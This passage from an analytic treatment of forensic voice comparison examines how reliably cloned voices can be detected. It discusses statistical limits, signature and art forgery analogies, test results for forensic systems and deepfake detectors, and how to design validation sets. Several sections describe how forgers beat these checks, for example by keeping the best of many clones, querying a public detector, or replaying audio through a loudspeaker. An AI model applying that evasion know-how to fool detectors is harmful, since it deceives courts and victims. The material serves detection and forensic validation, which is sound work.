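| 1,000 | under 0.1% | about 500 million |

Chakraborty and colleagues show that the TV between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, provided the two sources differ at all. The number of samples needed is of the order of 1/TV², so a forger who halves the difference forces the investigator to collect four times as many. (If the difference takes the form of a rare but conclusive feature, far fewer may do.)

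The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) presents both results, which don't conflict because one concerns a single sample and the other a large collection.

 Somebody with one disputed essay, or one eleven-second telephone call, is stuck with the single-sample limit.

Cutting the call into eleven pieces wouldn't help much. The pieces come from the same voice or program, on the same line, in the same minute, so if one piece misleads the examiner, the others probably will too. Chakraborty and colleagues also derive bounds for samples that depend on one another. But the forger may have chosen the whole call because it scored well throughout, in which case his selection affects every piece.

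The detector that achieves these results compares the probability of the samples under both the genuine and the forged source, so whoever builds it also has to know what forgeries look like. A large collection of the suspect's genuine speech doesn't provide that information.

### Signatures that agreed too well

Greater similarity can also count against the claim that an item is genuine, and in a famous American case it was the main evidence of forgery. The Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Nathan Clifford, Robinson v. Mandell (1868)* describes how Hetty Robinson claimed the whole estate of her aunt, Sylvia Ann Howland, worth about two million dollars. She produced an early will in her favor, with an added page that revoked all other wills, including later ones. The executor replied that Howland's signature on the added page was forged. His experts testified that it was identical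 to the undisputed signature on the will and that somebody must have traced it.

The Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce was one of the witnesses. His son Charles had laid 42 of Howland's signatures over one another in pairs and counted how many of the 30 downstrokes coincided. On average about six did, or one in five. In the disputed pair, all 30 coincided. Benjamin Peirce put the chance of this happening naturally at one in 2,666 millions of millions of millions.

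The calculation multiplies the chances for the 30 strokes as if they were independent, which is doubtful. If the pen starts in the right place at the right slant, many later strokes will also match. Suppose the strokes behaved like only five independent groups, so that the chance of complete agreement between genuine signatures was one in 3,125. Suppose also that a tracing would agree completely one time in ten. The evidence would still favor tracing, but by about 300 to 1, far less than Peirce's figure. The calculation has to include tracing because an improbable coincidence counts against a genuine signature only if another explanation makes it more probable.

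The court never ruled on the signature. Justice Clifford dismissed the case because Massachusetts law barred Robinson from testifying about an agreement with her dead aunt, and the rest of her evidence was insufficient.

A check that rewards only similarity would have given the disputed signature a perfect score, even though people vary and a copy without that variation is suspicious. The same can happen with voices. The man whose pitch averages 170 Hz varies between recordings with a standard deviation of 5 Hz, while a program reproduces his average with a standard deviation of only 1 Hz. A reading of exactly 170 Hz is about 4.8 times as probable from the program as from the man. A reading of 175 Hz, which resembles him less, is over 14,000 times as probable from the man as from the program.

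A forger can defeat an upper limit on similarity by making his program vary as much as the man does, because the LR is then 1 at every pitch. The limit therefore catches only forgers who aim for the closest possible match or copy one particular sample, and only if the examiner has that sample or knows how much genuine ones vary. It is still worth having because it takes little effort to apply. A questioned recording that repeated a word from a known recording exactly would point to copying.

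### False Vermeers among the true ones

The argument so far depends on the references being genuine. The Dutch painter Han van Meegeren showed what happens when they aren't by selling his own paintings in the 1930s and 1940s as seventeenth-century works by Johannes Vermeer.

Van Meegeren began with interiors of the kind Vermeer is famous for. Essential Vermeer's *van meegeren* explains that he gave them up because anyone could compare them with the Vermeers in museums. He avoided that comparison, in which his work would probably have fallen short, by painting a supposedly early, religious Vermeer with a composition based on Caravaggio. Scholars already suspected that Vermeer had been to Italy, and such a picture would have confirmed it. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, the Boymans museum in Rotterdam acquired the result, *The Supper at Emmaus*, in 1938, and it was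 the first of a series of biblical fakes. The article says it is impossible to see today how anyone took them for Vermeers.

In *Arte y autenticidad* (the Spanish version of "Art and Authenticity"), the philosopher Nelson Goodman explains how accepting some forgeries led experts to accept more. An expert judged whether an unfamiliar picture was enough like the accepted Vermeers to be by the same painter. Each van Meegeren forgery that passed joined the accepted Vermeers, which changed the standard for the next picture and made more mistakes inevitable.

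Suppose an examiner has four genuine recordings of a voice, with an average pitch of 120 Hz, and accepts any new recording within 10 Hz of the average of those already accepted. A forger submits a recording at 129 Hz. It passes, and the average rises to 121.8 Hz. His next two, at 131 and 133 Hz, are further from the real voice and would have failed at the start, but each passes because the average has risen. The average is then about 124.7 Hz, so the examiner would accept a forgery at 134 Hz and reject a genuine recording at 114 Hz.

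Van Meegeren's fraud came to light only because he confessed. Goodman writes that people then removed his pictures from the accepted Vermeers and could also group them as a separate class. With both groups available for comparison, even a moderately trained layman can tell a van Meegeren from a Vermeer, and a few known van Meegerens would have saved the earlier experts from their mistakes. Detectors of forged text also need samples from both sources. But knowing one forger's habits doesn't help an examiner recognize everyone else's work, and Goodman warns that the layman who can spot a van Meegeren may still mistake some lesser painter's work for a Vermeer.

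Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, thinks the damage spreads further than Goodman's account suggests. Undetected forgeries create false associations between qualities of paintings and misrepresent historical relationships, so they distort judgments about genuine works too. Removing the forgeries doesn't undo this. In the pitch example, the examiner would have to discard the three forgeries and also revisit every recording he had judged by the shifted average. Irvin also thinks exposed forgeries can be useful, and likens comparing them with originals to using a control group in an experiment.

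### Goodhart's law and ordinary mismatch

Economists call a general version of this problem Goodhart's law, often worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 1975, Charles Goodhart himself remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody puts pressure on them for purposes of control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this happens, only one of which requires an opponent. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes all four.

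| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score tracks the truth imperfectly, so the highest scorers are partly lucky | Police search 10,000 voices for the one closest to the caller's |
| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme scores | Two signatures coincide in every stroke |
| Causal | A change raises the score without affecting what the score should indicate | Police re-record the suspect on the caller's telephone, and the score rises whether or not he called |
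| Adversarial | Somebody games the score | A forger keeps the best of 300 clones |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional form the easiest to beat, because Bayes' theorem corrects for it. The examiners in the Australian call center case made roughly this correction when they compared the suspect only with men who also sounded like the caller. The correction works because those men's voices don't change while the examiner studies them.

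In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large. Similarity checks can show something like both. Once voice clones match the speaker's own distribution, passing the check adds no evidence that a recording is genuine, and in the Howland trial closer agreement counted against genuineness.

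Ordinary mismatch is a different problem, because nobody is optimizing anything. Calibration on suitable recordings can remove a shift in scores like the one between voice messages and telephone calls in the German police recordings. A forger, unlike a telephone line, might change in response to the correction. If laboratories begin to measure breathing, the next cloning program may imitate it, and even a sound validation against last year's clones would then be out of date.

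The date of the questioned recording limits how much the forger could have optimized for similarity. A call made in March can't come from software that appeared in June. The caller also couldn't have tuned his clone against a check that the laboratory adopted after the call, so if an examiner develops a new measurement while the case is pending, this forger never saw it.

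## What tests with cloned voices found

The likelihoods used so far for clones in the school case are invented. Researchers have tested real clones against forensic software, ordinary listeners and phonetic measurements. Most of the tests are small, and because they were designed to answer different questions, their error rates can't be compared directly.

### Forensic software

The forensic laboratories of Argentina's Supreme Court of Justice and National Gendarmerie use an automatic speaker-comparison system called FORENSIA. In *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*, Pedro Univaso and Eugenia San Segundo tested it on 12 genuine and 12 cloned recordings of 12 English-speaking public figures. The recordings came from In-the-Wild, a public collection whose clones are clips people posted online as deepfakes. The equal error rate (EER) was 6% when both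 recordings were genuine, 20% when one was a clone, and 20% when both were clones.

The second figure, an EER of 20%, probably means that the system matched clones with the people they imitated about 80% of the time, not that 20% of the clones fooled it. The article doesn't specify which pairs counted as correct matches, but an EER for clones compared with clones makes sense only if the system was supposed to match two clones of the same person. If the mixed comparisons worked the same way, the system was supposed to match each clone with the person it imitated. A suspect who says somebody cloned his voice would count those matches as errors. On this reading, perfect clones would have kept the EER at 6%, so the rise to 20% would show that the clones were imperfect, but not how well the system can tell a person from his clone.

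The sample is also tiny. If the figure rests on 12 clones, it represents two or three errors, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 5% to 50%. Univaso and San Segundo conclude that examiners should check for synthetic speech before comparing speakers, which is sensible on either reading.

In a German test, described in *Can Spoofed Voices Compromise an ASR system?*, Roegner, Werner and Braun (2026) recorded one man six times over three days and made 60 clones of his voice, half with a commercial program and half with an open-source one. They used Phonexia Voice Inspector, a forensic system, to compare the clones with four of his genuine recordings, first individually and then combined as a single reference.

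| Program | Clones rejected, one genuine recording as reference | Clones rejected, four recordings combined |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 100% of 120 comparisons | 50% of 30 comparisons |
| Open-source | 90% of 120 comparisons | 0% of 30 comparisons |

The system classified the clone and the man as different speakers in 81% of all 300 comparisons. That average is high mainly because 240 of the comparisons used a single reference recording. When the four recordings were combined, the system rejected only 15 of the 60 clones. This lower rate may be closer to casework, because examiners who have several known recordings may well combine them, as they did in the Australian validation. Some of the mistakes were more than marginal. In the combined test, the system accepted every open-source clone, with likelihood ratios further from 1, on average, than those of the commercial clones.

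The system also matched the man with himself in all ten genuine comparisons. But the test included no natural recordings of other men, so it can't show whether combining the references made the system more lenient toward clones in particular or toward all voices. Clones made from identical material sometimes got opposite verdicts, and a forger who keeps the best of many attempts depends on this variation.

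A conference abstract published by the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics (IAFPA, 2026) describes a test of a third forensic system, VOCALISE. Its developer, Oxford Wave Research, used an open-source program to clone seven speakers' voices and had the clones repeat the words of the real recordings. The abstract plots scores for only one speaker, whose clones scored much like other real recordings of him. It gives no error rates. The company recommends that laboratories use a deepfake detector, but it has a commercial interest in this because it makes one.

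### Accepting clones while telling them apart

Voice checks like those used by banks have had larger tests. For *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), Hong, Jiang and colleagues trained a speaker-verification network on more than a million recordings of natural speech. They set its threshold so that it would falsely accept one impostor in 10,000. Then they cloned the voices of 25 women and 25 men who spoke Mandarin, using 20 minutes of each person's speech and three open-source programs.

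| Kind of program | Clones accepted | Average similarity score | Highest possible LR of an acceptance, real speaker against clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice conversion | 43.1% | 0.558 | 2.3 |
| Text-to-speech, first program | 56.2% | 0.598 | 1.8 |
| Text-to-speech, second program | 82.7% | 0.679 | 1.2 |

The last column is calculated from the acceptance rates. Hong and colleagues don't report how often the network accepted the real speakers at this threshold, but even if it always did, an acceptance would be only 1 ÷ 0.827, or 1.2, times as probable for the real speaker as for a clone from the last program. The same acceptance could have an LR of up to 10,000 if the alternative is another person speaking naturally. If such clones made up 10% of the alternatives, the combined LR could not exceed about 12.

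The paper's abstract refers to "commercial speaker verification systems", but the experiment used a network that the researchers had trained themselves. A bank's system might do better or worse.

In *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting*, Candice Gerstner (2026) of the US National Security Agency reported results that seem to point the other way. Gerstner used TitaNet, a speaker-verification network trained only on real speech, to tell people from their clones. On the In-the-Wild collection of 58 public figures, it reached an AUROC of 0.91, where guessing would give 0.5. Three other speaker-verification networks had scored between 0.74 and 0.85 on the same collection, and the one with the design Hong and colleagues used scored 0.79. On 46 people recorded in video calls and cloned with a single program, TitaNet reached 0.98.

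A network can separate clones from real speakers quite well and still accept most of the clones. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.08, and average 0.75 for genuine recordings of a speaker and 0.60 for clones of his voice. The AUROC is then about 0.91. Other people's recordings score much lower than either, so an engineer trying to reject only those might set the threshold at 0.55. The network would then accept over 99% of the genuine recordings and 73% of the clones.

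An examiner who used the score itself would do better. In this example, a score of 0.75 is 5.8 times as probable from the real speaker as from a clone, and a score of 0.60 is 5.8 times as probable from a clone as from the real speaker. But a bad telephone line can also lower the score. In Gerstner's video-call test, the reference speech and the genuine test recordings came from the same collection, whereas the school has a shouted call and the police have an interview. If that mismatch lowered a genuine recording's score from 0.75 to 0.60, an examiner using these figures would count the lower score as evidence of cloning.

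### What listeners hear

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that ordinary listeners also do poorly. They judged a cloned voice and the original to be the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly recognized a cloned voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

These figures limit what a witness's impression can prove. Even if listeners always recognized two genuine recordings as the same person, the judgment "that's him" would have an LR of only 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, in favor of the real speaker over a clone. About 40% of the clones passed as human, so the judgment "that's a human voice" has an LR of at most 2.5. It would be 1.5 if listeners called only 60% of real voices human.

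How readily listeners answer "human" affects their accuracy, because someone who calls every recording human is right about all the real ones and wrong about all the clones. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners leaned toward answering "human" in tests with voice clones. Overall, clones did not sound more real than people, but some individual clones sounded more real than the person they copied.

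*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to cloned speech but did not improve their judgments. Longer training might still help, and these results don't show how well an experienced phonetician would do with time and measuring software.

Knowing the speaker might also help. In an eye-tracking experiment at Lancaster University, which IAFPA's abstracts also describe, 20 people learned to associate four women's voices with cartoon aliens and then heard real and converted speech. They recognized 40% of the real samples, and for only 30% of the converted ones did they correctly judge that none of the four women was speaking. Since they missed most of the real samples too, they had hardly learned the voices, so little can be inferred from their results about how well a colleague who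 has heard the suspect every day for years would do.

A study with a voice that much of the public already knows may be more informative about this. The University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (2026) announced in August that members of the public would compare genuine recordings of the actor with a synthetic replica of his voice, which ElevenLabs made under license. Ben Gibb-Reid of York and Jennifer Williams of the University of Southampton lead the study, which also looks for linguistic features that reveal that speech is synthetic. The announcement contains no results, and any results will cover one very famous man and a replica made with his consent, so they won't give an error rate for a suspect whom only his friends would recognize.

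### Single vowels and whole voices

Phonetic analysis has produced some of the more encouraging results. In their 2025 study, Yang and colleagues cloned three women and three men with two commercial services. They took four of the speakers from YouTube interviews and two from public collections of clean recordings. For each speaker, they fitted one statistical model to the real speech and another to the clones, and then calculated an LR for each test sample:

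LR = p(measurement | real speech of this person) ÷ p(measurement | clone of this person)

This is the LR against forgery that an examiner needs if the suspect says his voice was cloned, calculated here for individual sounds. The table shows how well each feature separated real speech from clones. Lower Cllr and EER values are better.

| Feature | Cllr, four interview speakers | EER | Cllr, two clean-recording speakers | EER |
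|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel in "foot" | 0.21–0.31 | 4–8% | 0.42–0.44 | 11–15% |
| Each speaker's second-best vowel | 0.40–0.61 | 11–18% | 0.64–0.76 | 20–28% |
| Long-term formant distribution | 0.66–0.87 | 21–33% | 0.81–0.94 | 28–38% |
| MFCCs | 0.76–0.89 | 28–35% | 0.90–0.92 | 34–37% |
| Long-term pitch | 0.86–0.91 | 31–38% | 0.96–0.97 | 42% |

Formants are the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract, which depend mainly on the position of the tongue and lips. For the first two rows, the researchers measured the lowest three formants in the middle of each vowel. The long-term distribution pools formant measurements from all the vowels. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) summarize the overall shape of the sound in 20-millisecond slices, whichever speech sound each contains.

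Pooling measurements from different vowels can hide errors in individual vowels. Suppose a clone's second formant is 100 Hz too high in "foot" and 100 Hz too low in "father". If the two vowels are equally common, the average is right although each vowel is wrong. Something similar happened with one of the real speakers. Her clone matched her long-term formant distribution almost perfectly, but its second formant was too low in the vowel of "father", as if the tongue were further back in the mouth.

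MFCCs have another drawback. When Yang and colleagues plotted the closely related sound energies from which MFCCs are calculated, two speakers differed from each other far more than either differed from the clone. A feature that shows whose voice a recording resembles can therefore be poor at showing whether that person spoke. Long-term pitch varies with mood and health, and a program can easily adjust it. Yang and colleagues also suspect that programs trained to minimize average error smooth away small personal habits, which would leave mistakes in particular vowels even when the voice as a whole sounds right.

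The result for "foot" needs some caution. As a baseline, the researchers also tried to tell apart two sessions of genuine speech by the same person, and "foot" was again the best vowel for all six speakers, with EERs of 17% to 28%. Clones were easier to separate from genuine speech than a second genuine session was, which supports the view that they miss something. But when a vowel separates one batch of genuine recordings from another, the separation may partly reflect microphones, noise or small numbers of examples. The clones were also easier to spot for the interview speakers, whose real recordings were noisier, as one would expect if recording conditions affected the results. The second row uses whichever vowel came second for each speaker, so it somewhat overstates how well clones can be detected.

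The method also needs far more speech than the eleven seconds the school has. Yang and colleagues suggest several hundred usable vowels, or about ten minutes of questioned speech, and a similar amount of verified speech from the same person. They did not test telephone recordings, and they state that their models would need further adjustment and validation before use in court.

Accent may offer some chance of detecting clones in shorter recordings. In July 2026, IAFPA published the first results from the York researchers' clones of 16 speakers. Yorkshire speakers use the same vowel in "trap" and "bath", but their text-to-speech clones began to separate the two, as southern English speakers do. Clones made by voice conversion kept much of the pronunciation of the man who supplied the input speech. He was from Yorkshire, so the southern speakers' converted clones lost the distinction between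 the two vowels.

An examiner could explain a mismatch like that to a jury without statistics. The mismatch also supports the earlier suggestion that an unusual dialect gives a speaker some protection against cloning. But this was an exploratory study without error rates, and all the conversions started from one man's speech. A suspect with a standard southern accent might get no protection.

### Showing a weakness and validating a method

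A single accepted clone is enough to disprove the claim that a system can't be fooled, and the tests above produced several. Examiners therefore shouldn't tell courts that a high similarity score rules out cloning. To state an LR against cloning, an examiner needs the probability of the findings for clones of people like the suspect under the conditions of the case. None of these tests supplies that probability for a real case.

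Counting clones makes the tests look bigger than they are. In the German test, all 30 open-source clones passed when the system had four reference recordings, but they all came from one program imitating one man. The same program might fail every time with another speaker. The favorable results have a similar limitation. TitaNet's AUROC of 0.98 covers 46 people but only one cloning program.

Voice-cloning programs differ too much for results from one to represent the others. In the Mandarin test, with the same speakers and threshold, one program's acceptance rate was nearly twice another's. A fourth program's rate could fall outside that range.

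The programs also change quickly. Univaso and San Segundo published their test in November 2025, but the In-the-Wild collection dates from 2022, so the clones were about three years old or older. The result is therefore a poor guide to a call made in 2026, though it may still be reasonable for one made in 2022.

Forensic laboratories are only starting to build the missing methods. *Developing a forensic methodology for deepfake audio detection* (Bartle, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by London's Metropolitan Police and the University of York. The project will look for useful phonetic and signal features in a large set of real and cloned recordings, then test them on held-back recordings. Cases may arise before the project is finished. The University of York's *Deepfakes as forensic evidence* notes that growing awareness of deepfakes makes them an increasingly plausible defense.

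### What a validation set with clones would need

If the suspect in the school case says that a colleague cloned him, the examiner needs test recordings for all three explanations of the call. Each test speaker would contribute to three kinds of comparison:

| Comparison | Questioned side | Known side |
|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | His own shouted telephone call | An interview with him |
| Different speaker | Another man's shouted telephone call | The same interview |
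| Clone | A clone of him shouting, sent through a telephone line | The same interview |

Results for clones have to stay separate from results for different-speaker pairs, because pooling them can hide a high error rate on clones. If a system wrongly accepts 1% of 10,000 different-speaker pairs and 80% of 100 clones, the pooled error rate is only 1.8% (180 errors in 10,100 comparisons).

Without real recordings for comparison, researchers may also blame synthesis for errors it didn't cause. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, matched clones of voice actors against a collection of actors' voices. False alarms were nearly as frequent when the test used the actors' real recordings, so the problem was that the collection contained too many similar voices.

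The clones and the real calls should differ only in their origin. If the real calls came through a telephone and the clones straight from a computer, a method could score well by recognizing the sound of the telephone. The recordings should therefore be similar in length, wording and vocal effort, and pass through the same kind of line. Shouted calls are particularly hard to match, because a program that copies a man's calm voice well may not be able to make it shout. Such a limitation would be useful evidence in the school case, but only a test with shouted speech could establish it.

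In a test of cloned voices, the number of speakers matters more than the number of clones. Even if real speakers always match, an examiner can say that a match is 100 times as probable with the suspect's real speech as with a clone only if at most 1% of clones match. If a test uses one clone from each of n speakers and none match, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, so getting the limit down to 1% takes about 300 speakers. Testing 30 clones from each of ten people would give weaker evidence, because clones of the same person tend to succeed or fail together.

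The Royal Canadian Mounted Police have already made a set larger than three hundred. According to IAFPA's abstracts, their researchers generated synthetic counterparts for recordings of 426 speakers in English and French, over several kinds of microphone and telephone. They were testing whether synthetic speech could replace real speech in research on poor recordings, so they reported no acceptance rates for clones. When they compared synthetic recordings with one another, poorer channels lowered the scores in much the same order as for real speech, but the scores were lower overall and varied less. Synthetic recordings therefore can't replace the real ones in the first two rows of the table.

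For the third row, the examiner has to choose several cloning programs that were available when the call was made, covering both text-to-speech and voice conversion. At least one program should appear only in the final test, because the examiner will seldom know which one the forger used. The voice conversion samples should also come from more than one source speaker. In another Lancaster study, with 212 listeners, the choice of source speaker significantly changed how often people judged a converted voice to be that of the person it imitated.

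The test must also let the forger choose among his attempts. For each speaker, the examiner could make 100 clones and report results for a random one, the best of ten and the best of 100, using a separate scoring program to pick the best. The clones should be made from recordings other than the interview used for comparison, because the colleague could not have had that interview. If the examiner will combine several known recordings of the suspect, the test should combine the same number, because combining recordings changed the German results so much.

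Finally, the laboratory should record the version of every program and keep the clones. Companies replace their voice models and don't always keep the old ones available, and a call made in 2026 may not reach a court until 2028. By then, those records and clones may be an examiner's only way to find out what a forger could have made in 2026.

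## Checks that can be added: detectors, challenges and custody

Building a validation set of clones for one case could take months, so many laboratories will want a quicker check. One option is a general detector of synthetic speech. Investigators can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on how the voice sounds, such as the phone company's records of the call.

### Detectors have references too

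A detector needs no recordings of the suspect, unlike the tests of individual vowels, but it still works by comparison. Its developers train it on many labeled recordings of other people's genuine speech and of past fakes, and it then sorts new recordings by which group they resemble more.

*From Scores to Evidence* (2026) describes a system that makes this comparison explicit. For each questioned recording, one part of the system finds the ten most similar recordings in a pool of 38,797 known real and fake ones, and their labels are combined in a vote on whether the questioned recording is real or fake. Before testing fakes from one family of programs, the researchers removed that family's recordings from the pool. The vote alone had an EER of 15.8%. Combining it with other measurements reduced the EER to 8.4%, though the best conventional network reached 6.7% on the same recordings.

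The kinds of fake used to train a detector can matter more than the number of recordings. Singh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Attacks Are Learned Equally in Speech Deepfake Detection*, trained detectors on six kinds of fake and tested them on 13 others. The best detector had an EER of 0.56%. Leaving two kinds of text-to-speech out of its training raised the EER to 17.8%, while leaving out a different two made no difference. Halving the number of text-to-speech recordings but keeping every kind raised the EER only to 0.70%. An examiner with a recording from an unknown program can't tell whether the detector's training lacked the kind of fake that matters.

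### ASVspoof 5

The best-known public test of detectors is ASVspoof, a series of competitions between research groups. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth edition, which divides its recordings into three sets. Competitors build their detectors with the first two, and the organizers rank the detectors on the third.

| Set | Speakers | Genuine recordings | Fakes | Kinds of fake |
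|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 18,797 | 163,560 | 8 |
| Development | 785 | 31,334 | 109,616 | 8 |
| Evaluation | 737 | 138,688 | 542,086 | 16 |

No speaker or kind of fake appears in more than one set, so the results show how well detectors work on fakes from programs that are new to them. The separation is incomplete, though, because several of the evaluation fakes are modified versions of development fakes.

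The fakes also come from forgers who aimed for similarity. The people who made the development and evaluation fakes tuned their programs by scoring their clones against stand-in speaker checks and detectors. The organizers put some of the clones through filters that make them harder to detect or more like the target speaker. But the forgers never had access to the competitors' detectors, so the test doesn't cover a forger who can query the examiner's system.

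The organizers' two baseline detectors had equal error rates of 29.1% and 36.0%. The best team that used only the supplied data reached 8.6%, and the best team that could also use outside data and pretrained networks reached 2.6%.

Those two winners ranked recordings well but gave poor likelihood ratios (LRs). The organizers had encouraged teams to submit the natural logarithm of an LR, but the winning systems submitted scores between 0 and 1. Read as logarithms, such scores mean LRs between 1 and 2.7 in favor of "genuine", so none of them can count as evidence of a fake. With such scores, even a detector that separated every recording perfectly couldn't get its Cllr below 0.73. The winner with outside data had a Cllr of 0.79 and accepted every fake at the organizers' preset threshold. The third-placed team had a slightly higher EER, 3.4%, but a Cllr of 0.19, so its scores would have been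 far more useful to a court.

Calibrating a detector helps only to the extent that new fakes resemble those used to calibrate it. In *WeDefense*, Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues (2026) calibrated a strong detector by logistic regression on the development set, then applied it to the evaluation set.

| | Development set | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| EER | 1.2% | 8.1% |
| Cllr before calibration | 0.403 | 1.279 |
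| Cllr after calibration | 0.076 | 0.564 |

A system that gives only two answers, each with the correct weight, would need to be right about 99% of the time to get a Cllr of 0.076, and about 87% of the time to get 0.564. The development figure of 0.076 is misleadingly low because the calibration used the same recordings. The evaluation figure of 0.564 is worse than it should be, given how well the detector ranks recordings. If the researchers had reduced the detector's output to "genuine" or "fake" at the threshold where both error rates were 8.1%, and given each answer its correct weight of about 11, the Cllr would have been 0.41. But finding that threshold and weight requires examples of the new fakes, which an examiner may not have.

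Results from other collections were worse. A detector that Zhang and colleagues trained on a different set of fakes had an EER of 0.8% on new recordings from that set and 34.5% on ASVspoof 5. The EER of an older type of network rose from 21.8% on the ASVspoof 5 development set to 50.4% on the evaluation set, which is no better than guessing. The researchers attribute the increase to filters aimed at that type of network.

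Resemblance to real speech can mislead a detector. One program in the development set makes fake sentences by joining pieces of real recordings. In *From Scores to Evidence*, a simple detector gave this program's fakes an average probability of 0.945 of being genuine, but gave real speech only 0.627. The detector's equal error rate (EER) on these fakes was 81%, so reversing its decisions would have made it more accurate on them.

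### Who measured the error rates below 1%

By late 2026, commercial detectors had EERs on ASVspoof 5 far below those of the competition's winners. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, report 0.14% for a detector that their own company sells. They list four competitors with EERs between 0.38% and 0.79%, taken from a public leaderboard run by academics. They warn that the leaderboard doesn't state which part of the evaluation set it uses, so the comparison is rough.

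The improvement is real and extends to calibration. ARCAS had a Cllr of 0.015 on the same evaluation set where the calibrated WeDefense detector had 0.564. But the fakes in that set date from 2024 or earlier and include the output of publicly available programs. A developer in 2026 could easily have trained a detector on speech from the same programs without using the benchmark itself. ARCAS also ranked first of 28 systems, with 99.93% accuracy, on a leaderboard that keeps its answers private, which is better evidence of improvement.

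To their credit, Selvarajan and colleagues also published the conditions in which their detector did badly. The last column below gives an LR for a genuine recording against a fake, calculated from their rates.

| Test material | Fakes caught | Genuine recordings wrongly flagged | LR of the verdict "genuine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 99.94% | 0.16% | about 1,800 |
| Clips from social media | 78.8% | 4.3% | 4.5 |
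| Speech played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded | 57.6% | 0.6% | 2.3 |
| Genuine recordings with one word replaced | 31–37% | not tested | unknown |

In the school case, the colleague could have played the clone from a laptop into a telephone. The third row would then be the closest match, and a verdict of "genuine" would be worth about 2.3, not 1,800. Changing the detector's threshold wouldn't help much, because the detector usually gave the fakes it missed a very low probability of being fake. In the social media test, that probability was 0.7% or less for half of them.

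The same social media clips were much harder for academic detectors. In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected the clips, in 14 languages, from seven platforms and tested eleven detectors on them. All eleven had EERs between 40% and 50%, though one had an EER of 0.15% on ASVspoof 2019. Li and colleagues labeled some clips as fake because the speaker said something wildly out of character, so a few labels may be wrong, but that can hardly explain results this close to guessing.

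An average error rate over many programs is also a poor guide to the rate for any one of them. In *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), an academic detector had an overall EER of 3.6% on ASVspoof 5, but its EER was 0.5% for the easiest program and 7.7% for the hardest, a ready-made version of the public program YourTTS. The same program produced nearly half of the fakes that ARCAS missed. Results vary as much between collections. *Speech DF Arena* (2025) introduced a leaderboard that tests detectors on 14 collections, and *Teffic-Audio* (2026) lists one proprietary detector whose accuracy ranged from 69% to 98%.

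The simplest detectors can fail completely. In *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*, Univaso and San Segundo trained one on averaged MFCCs, which summarise overall sound shape and also did poorly in the phonetic tests. Its precision, the share of its "clone" verdicts that were right, was 0.98 on new recordings from the same collection and 0.50 on recordings from another. There it flagged 11 of 12 clones and 11 of 12 genuine recordings, so a "clone" verdict had an LR of 1. Twenty-four recordings are too few for a precise error rate, but enough to rule out using this detector on that material.

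The same researchers tested a commercial detector from Hive on one cloned sentence. It gave the sentence a 1.00 probability of being synthetic. When they added babble, the sound of many people talking, at one hundredth of the power of the speech, the probability fell to 0.05. Severe clipping, the distortion that occurs when a signal is too loud for the equipment, reduced it to 0.00. White noise and music had little effect. A test on one sentence can't establish the detector's miss rate, but someone shouting into a telephone in a busy room might well produce both babble and clipping.

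Training detectors on newer fakes can create new false alarms. Neural codecs are networks that compress speech for transmission and then rebuild it, and some cloning programs also use them. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) found that EERs rose by at least 9.8 percentage points when the genuine speech in a test had also passed through neural codecs. A detector that has learned to recognize a codec's traces may therefore flag a real person's speech as fake if the call went through that codec.

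Selvarajan and colleagues state that a benchmark like theirs doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the detector. If the public can query a detector, a forger can use it to choose among his 300 clones. The total-variation bound also applies to detectors, so if clones come close enough to real speech, no amount of training will allow a strong verdict from one short recording.

### Following the file and the call

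Chain of custody is the record of who has held evidence and what they did with it. For a digital file, it usually includes a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if they change. If the school calculated a hash on the day of the call and the laboratory's copy gives the same one, nobody has changed the file since. To defeat this check, a forger would have to alter the file before anyone calculated the hash, or have help from someone who handled it.

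Custody begins when the school's system records the call, so it can't rule out a clone played over the line. It is more useful for the known recording, because detectives who interviewed the suspect face to face know whose voice they recorded. An unbroken record of custody then prevents anyone from adding a false reference to the genuine ones, as van Meegeren did with his Vermeers.

Telephone records show which account placed a call and when, and for a mobile phone, roughly where it was. A forger would have to use the suspect's phone or make the records point to it. But the number on the recipient's screen is easy to fake. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November and skip the state's primary. The screen showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. American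 carriers digitally sign calls to vouch for the number, and the carrier that sent these calls had given them the highest grade of assurance. It later paid a million dollars to settle with the Federal Communications Commission. Investigators still traced the calls through company records to a political consultant, Steven Kramer, who admitted commissioning them.

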